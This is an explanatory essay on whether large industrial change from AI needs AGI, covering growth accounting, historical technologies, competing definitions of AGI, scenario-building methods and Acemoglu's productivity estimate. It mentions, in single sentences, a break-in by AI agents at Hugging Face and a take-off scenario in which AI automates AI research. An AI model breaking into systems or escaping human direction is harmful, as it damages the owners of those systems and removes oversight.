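# Does large industrial change from AI require AGI? The assumptions behind AI scenarios for industry

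## What counts as large industrial change, and what counts as AGI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming, reading medical scans or planning delivery routes. Companies now use it in offices, laboratories and factories, but economists and AI developers disagree widely about how it will affect industry. Projections for the next decade range from a total gain of about one percent of gross domestic product (GDP) to growth above ten percent a year.

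A common assumption is that large industrial change from AI requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at human level or better. If that is true, the size of the change depends mostly on whether and when someone builds AGI; if not, more limited AI could remake large parts of the economy. The assumption is hard to test because "large change" can mean anything from cheaper customer service to a second industrial revolution, and the companies that build AI do not agree on what AGI is.

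### Output, productivity and tasks

GDP is the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour of work. It rises when workers get more equipment, or when better technology or organization lets firms produce more with the same workers and equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labor and capital, measures only the second kind of improvement.

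Economists pull the two apart with a method called growth accounting. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, sets out the standard version:

ΔY/Y = s_K × ΔK/K + s_L × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor and A is TFP. Δ is the change over a year, and s_K and s_L are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Economists don't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the capital and labor terms from output growth. The result therefore includes measurement error as well as new technology. In Britain between 1831 and 1873, output grew by 2.4 percent a year. More capital accounts for 0.90 percentage points of that and more labor for 0.75, which leaves 0.75 for TFP.

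Much economic work on AI starts with the tasks that make up a job, so it can account for AI that does only some of them. A factory maintenance engineer, for example, reads sensor logs, diagnoses the fault, orders a part and fits it. An AI system might read the logs and diagnose the fault without being able to fit the part.

### Three sizes of change

*Sector restructuring* means a large change in one industry's costs, output, methods or employment, whether or not national growth changes much. For example, freight companies could replace most of their drivers and GDP might hardly change. A *level gain* is a one-time rise in output above the path it would have followed without AI, after which growth returns to its old rate. *Growth acceleration* is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate of the whole economy.

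A level gain and an acceleration in growth look alike while they are under way. Suppose AI eventually makes an economy ten percent larger than it would have been, and the gain takes ten years to come through. Annual growth would be just under one percentage point higher during those years. A country used to two percent growth would report about three percent for a decade and then two percent again, so the data from that decade could not distinguish the level gain from an acceleration.

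Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish three kinds of acceleration: a permanent step up in the growth rate, a growth rate that keeps rising, and a mathematical explosion in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Physics rules out both the explosion and endless exponential growth, but they note that growth could resemble one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or some other limit stops it. Their example of a permanent step is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over two percent a year.

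Growth rates are hard to judge by feel. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working back to the growth rate. If output multiplies by N over T years, average yearly growth is N^(1/T) − 1. A doubling in 15 years is 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise is 16.6 percent.

| Yearly growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
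|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the present US rate) | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

People in the AI industry predict rates from the lower half of this table. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that mentions 30 percent or more. Four or five percent sounds modest by comparison, but it would double the economy in about 15 years.

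These figures are averages, and growth would rise gradually. If it stays at two percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten. Forecasting a given level by a given year therefore implies faster growth later on, and the longer growth stays slow, the faster it must be afterwards.

### What steam, electricity and computers did to growth

Steam power transformed cotton spinning, mining and transport. British steam engines supplied about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and more than nine and a half million in 1907. Yet using growth accounting, Crafts estimated that steam engines and railways together added only 0.01 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Their contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, some eighty years after James Watt's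 patent.

A technology's contribution through investment, including AI's, is its growth multiplied by its share of income. Between 1850 and 1870 steam horsepower per worker grew fast, by 5.2 percent a year. But income from stationary steam engines was only 1.2 percent of national income, so their contribution was 0.06 percentage points a year (5.2 percent times 1.2 percent). Even in 1870 almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services hardly used it.

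A very large change within one sector has a smaller effect on national growth, as electrification in the United States shows. In the 1920s, American manufacturers replaced the central engine, shafts and belts in their factories with a separate electric motor on each machine, which let them redesign the whole building. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, reports that TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.5 percent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 percent in 1919–29. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright had earlier attributed 2.4 points of manufacturing's TFP growth to the new motors. Manufacturing made up about 30 percent of the economy, so the motors added roughly 0.7 points to national TFP growth. Including investment in power stations and equipment, electricity contributed 0.98 points a year to US growth in the 1920s and 0.56 points a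 year over 1899–1929.

Information technology did at least as well. On Crafts's figures, it contributed 0.69 points a year to US growth in 1974–90, when economists were complaining that computers did nothing for productivity, and 1.86 points a year in 1996–2000. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists and AI experts, cites a smaller figure for the same boom, a jump of 0.6 points in TFP growth. That figure covers only the rise in TFP growth, whereas the 1.86 points include all the computers, software and telecom equipment that firms bought. The last decade in which US growth exceeded 3.5 percent a year was 1992–2001.

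Growth accounts can overstate a technology's effect because they measure what it contributed, not how much slower growth would have been without it. Without steam engines, for example, mill owners would have built more water wheels. Leaving out spillovers has the opposite effect, making the estimates too low. Crafts's estimate for electricity assumes that factories gained from reorganizing but offices did not, and the steam figures omit spillovers altogether. He also calculated an upper bound for steam by crediting it with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron, but this added only 0.22 percentage points a year.

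The Industrial Revolution permanently raised economic growth, as in Trammell and Korinek's example. But steam contributed far too little to explain that change alone, and historians generally credit a combination of inventions and institutions.

### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by performance in the labor market, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." "Most" allows for a good deal of work that people still do better, and the wording does not exclude physical work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

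Google DeepMind, another leading developer, has launched an essay platform called the DeepMind Institute, which defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). This is a demanding standard, since human brains produced general relativity. Demis Hassabis, one of the institute's directors, has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

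Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, distinguishes *minimal AGI*, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from *full AGI*, which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* also describes Legg's test. A system must first pass a broad set of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with full access to it then search for weak points for months, and the system passes only if they find none. A system with many successes but one persistent gap would therefore fail.

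Economists who model extreme automation use an even wider definition. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), AGI exists once computing power can, in principle, do every kind of work the economy values. This includes therapy, nursing and physical work, with computers controlling the machinery. For each kind of work, Restrepo defines α as the amount of computation needed to replicate one unit of it. If no amount is enough, α is infinite, so AGI means that every α is finite. The definition concerns only what is feasible, so people could keep doing some tasks indefinitely because computing power has better uses elsewhere.

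So a system could satisfy Legg's minimal definition and fall far short of Restrepo's because no robot could yet fit pipes. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined this kind of disagreement by testing one claim against several families of definitions. The claim was that generative AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without data on whether AI was replacing labor.

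From here on, AGI has the meaning given at the start: AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at human level or better. This is stricter than the charter's "most" and leaves out physical work, which has its own obstacles. AGI in this sense can be one system or many specialized systems that cover the work between them, because the difference would not matter to an employer. *Tool AI* assists people or does bounded tasks under their direction, without replacing them across all cognitive work.

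The range between tool AI and AGI is wide, and the best current systems fall within it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Legg called such declarations premature.

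Astra is broad. It solved 97.6 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like worlds with no instructions, it scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions and 99.9 percent when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It can also work on its own for long stretches. Yet it scored only 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. This unevenness matters because the definition requires essentially all cognitive work, though a low score on a hard test does not prove that a person would do better.

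In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Autonomy, the ability to work without step-by-step direction, is arguably a third dimension.

A high average score can hide a serious gap in a model's abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten abilities adapted from human intelligence tests. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57 percent overall but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Newer models have scored higher overall, but the paper warns that even a system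 that scored 90 percent could in effect be an amnesiac. Such a system could not do the many jobs that require remembering what happened last week.

### Transformative AI and the problem of defining by effect

*Transformative AI* is a different kind of term. It names AI by its economic effect, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever abilities produce it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put it in roughly these terms in 2016. Later writers used the phrase more loosely, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to tidy it up by distinguishing three levels:

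- *Narrowly transformative AI* changes one domain in a way that nobody can practically reverse, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative AI*, in their middle sense, does the same across most of life and society and brings a pervasive rise in productivity. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are their parallels.
- *Radically transformative AI* matches the agricultural or industrial revolution and shifts the long-run measures of human progress.

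The levels correspond only roughly to sector restructuring, level gain and growth acceleration, because their criterion is irreversibility. AI surveillance, for example, could permanently change policing without adding to GDP. Only the top level meets Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which is the one used here.

A term defined by AI's effects lets forecasters discuss consequences without settling what intelligence is. But it doesn't work as a definition of AGI when the question is whether large change requires AGI. If any AI that causes an industrial revolution counts as AGI, the answer is yes by definition. A definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which AGI is AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, has the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. They use a separate term, "Replacement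 AI," for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

Definitions that mix capability with economic effect can blur the line between AGI and large industrial change. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, set the threshold at AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and it explicitly counted collections of narrow systems. This threshold measures AI's effect on employment, so a very capable technology could stay below it for years if rollout were slow.

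Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone believe even their radical level of change is plausible without fully human-level AI. One route is a large set of separate AI services that together perform all economically relevant tasks. Under the definition used here, a set that covered the cognitive tasks would already be AGI, so this route removes little more than the need for a single humanlike mind. The other route is AI that automates substantial parts of scientific research and speeds up discovery while people still do the rest. That would be radical change without AGI, provided the work left to people did not hold back overall progress.

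## How scenario outlooks for AI in industry are built

A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome, such as a 30 percent chance that AI raises productivity in American factories by a tenth before 2030. Readers can check it against the statistics, and a forecaster who makes many forecasts builds a track record. A scenario is a conditional statement, such as "if models keep improving and manufacturers adopt them quickly, productivity will rise by a tenth." Its author claims that the outcome follows from the assumptions but takes no position on whether the assumptions will hold.

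People easily mistake a detailed scenario for a prediction, because detail makes a story more convincing. But detail also makes the story less likely. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance of all ten is about 35 percent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report a criticism of this kind in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. The criticism is aimed at stories such as *AI 2027*, in which AI comes to automate AI research. Defenders reply that spelling out the steps forces critics to name the ones they reject.

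Forecasts have a different weakness, which is that a company can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether its own decisions would change the odds. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two approaches in conditional questions, such as how the forecast would change under a different level of investment or a different policy.

### Stories built from uncertainties

The simplest narrative method starts with two important questions that nobody can yet answer. The author draws them as crossing axes and writes a story for each of the four quadrants. The consultancy Deloitte calls this the "axes of uncertainty" method in *Generative AI and the future enterprise*. For AI and jobs, the obvious pair in O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* is how fast AI's ability to replace human work grows and how quickly employers adopt it. One quadrant then has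 very capable AI that few firms use, and the opposite one has modest AI in use nearly everywhere. Planners look for actions that make sense in all four quadrants rather than planning for only one.

Scott Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton business school, wrote *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (2026) for company leaders. He starts from six months of AI news, which he thinks often points in very different directions. One example is the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An executive could take it as proof of how capable agents have become, or as a reason to expect regulators and customers to slow adoption. Those readings lead to different business plans, and the four scenarios let a company prepare for both.

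Morphological analysis can cover more uncertainties than two axes can. The author lists many uncertainties, gives each a few possible states, generates every combination and discards those that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used this method to build the five scenarios in *The future of AI* and documented the process in unusual detail.

The team began with 25 parameters that could change major policy or investment decisions. It cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Three of the questions are whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Nine yes-or-no questions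 have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

To thin these out, the team looked at pairs and triplets of answers. It judged, for instance, that the United States and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI could speed up its own development. Dropping that one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team grouped the survivors into about ten stories, wrote them out year by year and revised them with 20 outside experts. The work took from August 2024 to April 2025 and produced five scenarios with two endings each:

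- In *Plateau*, developers run out of high-quality training data, agents keep failing at long tasks and investors pull back. AI settles into useful but narrow applications.
- In *Big AI*, a few companies sell specialized agents that transform whole sectors, from coding to finance to drug discovery, while people still set the goals and oversee the work.
- In *Diplomacy*, a major AI incident brings a sharp slowdown in the growth of training runs.
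- In *Arms Race*, state-backed American and Chinese projects compete for a decisive advantage.
- In *Take-off*, AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows.

Several choices by the Centre for Future Generations limit what a manufacturer or a bank can learn from the result. The team classed the uptake of AI and the loss of jobs as "downstream", meaning that they follow mostly from how capable AI is and who controls it, and included neither in the nine questions. That is reasonable for a study aimed at AI policy, but in industry the speed of uptake has often decided when a technology paid off, as it did with steam. The team also classed chip shortages and a global recession as "upstream" causes and deliberately left out most sector-specific change.

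A future missing from the set isn't necessarily improbable, either. The team left out the case where anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The team also drew the numbers in the scenarios' graphs from the stories, so the numbers can't serve as evidence for any scenario, though they make the scenarios easier to compare. For example, the computing power behind the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau* and 3.5-fold in *Take-off*.

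### Capability trajectories

Other outlooks leave out politics and describe only how far AI itself might advance. One is *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They reviewed recent progress and the main uncertainties about it, including whether developers can keep obtaining the inputs they need. They then used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of scales for what AI can do, to describe where systems might stand in 2030. In the four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and each scenario has several variations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes all four and treats them as plausible.

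In the stalled scenario, AI in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take a person hours, but it makes things up, fails in unfamiliar conditions and needs people to give it context and review its work. Progress could stall if larger training runs brought diminishing returns, computing power ran short, investment fell sharply or nobody found a major new algorithm. Companies would still spend years putting these systems to use, so the level of output could rise considerably even if AI's capabilities stalled.

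The stall in the OECD's scenario begins after 2025, but AI has advanced since then. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) writes in *AI Scenarios 2030* that, as of 2026, AI systems already work with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains. The OECD's stalled case therefore needs a higher starting level if it is used today.

The OECD offers its scenarios as a baseline for studying impacts, so an analyst who wants an industry outlook has to add adoption, costs and all other factors. GO-Science's five scenarios cover three capability trajectories and also include adoption and worker displacement as separate uncertainties. Only Take-Off follows the top trajectory, where AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other four scenarios (Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy) share the two lower trajectories, so at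 least one level of AI ability leads to more than one kind of economy.

Economists also use two other methods. A calibrated model uses equations to turn an assumed path of AI capability into figures for GDP, wages and unemployment, as in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In a conditional survey, researchers ask experts for forecasts that assume a given capability scenario, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with economists.

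### From what AI can do to what an industry produces

The reasoning behind an outlook for a single sector has five links, whichever method its author uses. At each link, the author can assume something close to AGI without saying so. The factory maintenance engineer is again the example.

The first step is to estimate technical potential, which is the share of a sector's work that AI could do or help with by a given date. In machine repair, for example, AI can read the logs and suggest a diagnosis, but it can't fit the part. Some authors score tasks against a system that doesn't exist yet and count everything people do on a computer as within reach by, say, 2035. For office work, that amounts to assuming AGI, even if the author only calls it "exposure". The Centre for Future Generations sets a much lower bar for economically useful agents, which must reliably carry out clearly bounded tasks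 of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paying jobs.

The next link is adoption, the share of that work in which firms use AI. Sarma and colleagues note that electrification took two to four decades after its first adoption to raise productivity across American manufacturing. They add that software spreads much faster than motors, and that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. An outlook in which every factory uses AI for maintenance within five years requires either managers who reorganize far faster than their predecessors did or AI that connects itself to decades-old machinery, rewrites the procedures and trains the staff. Such AI would need very broad ability. An author who copies the adoption curve from electrification implicitly assumes that AI will not speed up its own adoption in this way.

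The saving per use depends on the AI's reliability as much as on its skill. If the engineer has to check every diagnosis, the plant saves much less than it would if the engineer could trust them. Estimates based on the cost of fully automated work leave out this checking, even in the rare cases where a narrow system is most likely to fail. Estimates based on users' reports can also be wrong. In a trial of early-2025 coding tools that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the trial still shows how wrong people can be about their own time savings.

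The next step is to translate the hours saved into effects on the sector, such as lower prices, more output or fewer jobs. A faster diagnosis adds little if the machine still stands idle for two days until the part arrives. Applying the saving on diagnosis to the whole maintenance budget means assuming that AI will also take over ordering and fitting the part.

Finally, the author uses a standard formula to weight each sector's gain by the sector's size and add up the results. An author who applies a gain measured in software or customer service to farming and nursing tacitly assumes that AI is general. An outlook in which AI speeds up science in every field also requires broader AI than the sector estimates do, and it moves from a level gain toward growth acceleration.

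Many scenario sets merge all five links into a single axis called "AI progress", which combines ability, reliability, cost and use. The Centre for Future Generations sums up its set with two variables, one of which is whether progress is fast or gradual. This variable ties speed to breadth, because fast progress leads to "fully autonomous, general-purpose AI agents" and gradual progress to "narrower, application-specific systems". The *Plateau* scenario also combines technical limits with slow adoption and scarce funding, although cheap, mature technology might well spread quickly.

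Business scenarios can tie large change to AGI more directly. In its introduction, the Entrepreneurs' Organization's *Embrace the AI Tipping Point* describes AGI as only a few years away, and its capability axis starts at today's "narrow" AI. *Four AI futures for enterprise tech*, from the accounting firm EY, describes a "Growth" future in terms of agentic workflows and a "Transform" future in terms of AGI. A company that plans with EY's scenarios will associate transformation with AGI because EY defined it that way.

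*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) assembles its scenarios from other people's outlooks, which makes them hard to compare. In "Widespread adoption", AI adds 7 percent to world GDP over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. In "Intelligence explosion", growth is 30 percent a year. The first scenario is named for how many firms use AI and the second for how capable AI is. Both factors change between the scenarios, so a reader can't tell how much of the extra growth comes from each.

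Limited AI that spreads fast is the missing case, and it matters most for whether large change requires AGI. Sarma and colleagues do consider it. They treat the speed of capability gains and of diffusion as separate questions, and argue that gradual gains with rapid diffusion could transform the economy substantially "even without dramatic capability jumps." *Big AI* comes close to this combination, since its agents remake whole sectors under human oversight. The Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario is less ambiguous because it rules out AGI from the start.

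### What the RAND review finds wrong

Sarma and colleagues rated the robustness of the signals that planners use. They gave high ratings to trends in computing power and capital investment. They gave low ratings to forecasts of economic impact, because economists and computer scientists disagree and how AI diffuses is poorly understood. According to their review, the field has no models with validated parameters that link technical capability to changes in society. Even predicting programmers' output from AI's coding ability is difficult, since coding tests leave out large, changing codebases and the need to work with colleagues. Sarma and colleagues want models for individual sectors that include each sector's barriers to adoption, and more economists working on them.

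The review also finds that people confuse three events: a capability exists in a laboratory, firms deploy it widely, and the economy measurably changes. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the third, so one expert can predict AGI by 2030, another can predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The researchers would probably give earlier dates now, but the 69-year gap is still a reason not to use an AGI date as the date of automation in an industry outlook.

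Track records are little help in judging these outlooks. Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. In an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Chipmakers turned Moore's Law, an observation about the pace of progress in chips, into a shared plan and invested to keep to it. An optimistic outlook for AI in industry could attract investment in the same way.

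The review is not a systematic survey of the literature, and language models drafted most of the text under human direction and checking. The authors also assume that AI progress continues at some rate. They consider another "AI winter" plausible but do not develop a stagnation scenario, so their advice is least developed for scenarios with slow progress.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about how technology develops over the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with rapid growth and then a plateau, but holds that new technologies take over in time to keep overall progress exponential. A plateau scenario assumes that today's models follow a single S-curve, while a take-off scenario assumes that the next curve will begin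 before this one flattens. Better data on how current models work would not show which is right, so an outlook should state this choice as an assumption.

### Do scenario sets favor a comfortable middle?

Sarma and colleagues warn planners not to anchor on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures." Scenario sets can encourage this anchoring when they put a boom at one end and a bust at the other and give no probabilities. Readers then supply their own probabilities, and the middle case looks like the sensible one.

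The Soft Machines blog essay *The economic impact of AI* describes scenarios ranging from an intelligence explosion to a financial crash. In the middle scenario, "Excel in prose", language models automate verbal reasoning much as spreadsheets automated bookkeeping. Productivity growth recovers and perhaps doubles, to the rates of the 1990s, but results in biotechnology and healthcare are disappointing. The essay takes no position on which scenario is most likely, but it places this one close to the consensus of economists and policymakers outside the AI business.

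Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks. Cautious expectations have been more accurate for economic effects. A study of Danish workers found very little impact through early 2024. Newer American figures are harder to interpret. Soft Machines reports faster productivity growth since 2023 in service industries that use technology, and considers it at least plausible that AI explains some of it. A planner who took the middle case for everything would have underestimated what the models could do and, at least until 2024, overestimated their economic effects. This mistake is hard to avoid when a scenario puts AI's abilities and its use on one axis.

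The criticism does not apply to every scenario set. A set built on two crossing axes has no middle scenario, and the Centre for Future Generations says that "there is no business-as-usual scenario." If anything, its set leans the other way, since the team kept the futures that would worry a policymaker and dropped some less alarming ones.

Defenders of scenarios reply that a company should test its plans against the whole set and keep what works in every scenario, rather than pick one. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) lists such "no-regret" strategies, including investment in data governance and "Start small, build fast, scale what works." This is a good reply for cheap or reversible decisions. A factory that puts its machine data in order, for example, will benefit in both *Plateau* and *Take-off*. But a well-run firm would often follow advice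 that suits every scenario even if it had never seen the scenarios.

A utility deciding how big a power station to build, or a chemical company planning a plant that will run for thirty years, has to bet on how demand will change, so it needs probabilities as well as scenarios. Without probabilities, planners tend to treat the middle scenario as the forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that pay off in any scenario from those that depend on timing. For the second kind, they want planners to write down their assumptions and name in advance the events that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

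## From affected tasks to national output: the basic calculation

In most forecasts of gradual adoption, AI's effect on national productivity is the share of all costs that goes to the tasks AI affects, multiplied by the fraction of those costs that AI saves. For example, if diagnosing faults in factory machines made up 0.5 percent of all costs and AI made it 20 percent cheaper, productivity across the economy would rise by 0.1 percent.

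Economists call the rule Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, produced its best-known application to AI, and his estimate is near the bottom of the published range. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got an estimate ten times as large.

### Why a multiplication is enough

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives the rule for an economy that makes one final good out of many tasks. GDP, written Y, is the sum of each task's output y multiplied by its price p:

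Y = Σ p_i × y_i

Now suppose AI lets the same workers and machines produce slightly more of some tasks. Prices will move and firms will shift people between tasks, but for a small change these adjustments add almost nothing to output. In a competitive economy, firms have already put workers where they are worth most. An extra hour is therefore worth about as much in one task as in the next, and moving a few hours around gains very little. What remains is

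ΔY/Y = Σ (p_i × y_i / Y) × (Δy_i / y_i)

The first bracket is the task's share of GDP. The second is how much more of the task the economy gets from the same inputs, which for small changes equals the cost saving. Labor and capital have not changed, so the whole rise counts as TFP.

This derivation does not depend on AGI. The rule applies whether AI does a task outright or helps a worker do it faster, and it would apply equally to a better lathe. A more capable AI changes the result only if it affects more work or saves more on each task.

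### Acemoglu's estimate, number by number

For AI over ten years, Acemoglu splits the rule into four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share profitable to automate × labor saving × labor's share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The 20 percent comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 sort 19,265 tasks in O*NET, a catalogue of American occupations, by the share of each task that language models and software built on them could do. Acemoglu counted only the tasks where AI could affect more than half of the activities, and weighted each occupation by its total wages.

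An exposed task isn't always worth automating, because the AI system can cost more than the labor it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that for computer vision, AI that interprets images, automation would save money in 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu had no such figure for other kinds of AI, so he applied 23 percent to all of them, and admits that this is "not an innocuous step." Multiplying the exposed tasks' 20 percent share of GDP by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

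The labor saving of 27 percent is the average of two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave office workers short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer service firm that gave some of its staff an AI assistant. The assistant raised their speed by 14 percent on average but did not speed up the best fifth. In a third experiment, programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu left it out because the task was unusually well defined and the tool's training data covered it thoroughly. Including it would raise the final estimate to 0.89 percent.

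The average also mixes a 40 percent reduction in time with a 14 percent gain in output per hour. Taking 40 percent less time means producing 67 percent more per hour. On the logarithmic scale that the theorem uses, the two gains in output per hour average about 32 percent, and the final estimate becomes 0.8 percent.

Firms also pay for machines and buildings, which AI doesn't make cheaper in this calculation. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the exposed industries, so saving 27 percent on labor saves 14.4 percent overall. Multiplying that 14.4 percent by 4.6 percent of GDP gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

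The April 2024 draft gave an earlier figure of 0.71 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the draft's abstract. The draft probably used a labor share of 57 percent, since Aghion and Bunel attribute that value to Acemoglu and it reproduces 0.71 exactly.

Acemoglu considers even 0.66 percent an upper bound, partly because the experiments tested tasks that AI learns easily. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg, success is observable and follows from a few simple actions. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because many things could explain it and nobody has a large, reliable record of correct diagnoses. An AI system then has to learn from what doctors usually do, so it will tend to perform like an average doctor. Acemoglu classified about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and assumed a labor saving of 7 percent on it, half the customer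 service figure. That lowers the total to 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is a guess, but even with no saving on hard tasks, the total would be 0.48 percent.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. If the capital stock grows in line with output, the TFP gain is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.75, where 0.43 is capital's share of income. This gives a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, which is the source of the one-percent figure at the bottom of the published range. An investment boom like those that followed earlier automation technologies would raise the gain to between 1.4 and 1.56 percent. Consumers would not benefit from the additional GDP, because the extra investment comes out of consumption.

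### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with different inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs line by line. The last column of the table below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and switches to Aghion and Bunel's values one row at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the switch |
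|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The result is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the calculation multiplies the inputs together, so the results differ by more.

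Exposure accounts for almost half of the gap on a logarithmic scale and is the least well supported of Aghion and Bunel's changes. Their figure of 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that occupations require rather than the tasks they involve. The two task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel cite arrive at 19.9 and 18.5 percent. Pizzinelli and colleagues also measured a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. A measure this broad probably includes a lot of work that AI affects only slightly, but the formula applies the same saving to all of it, and that saving was measured on tasks that suited AI well.

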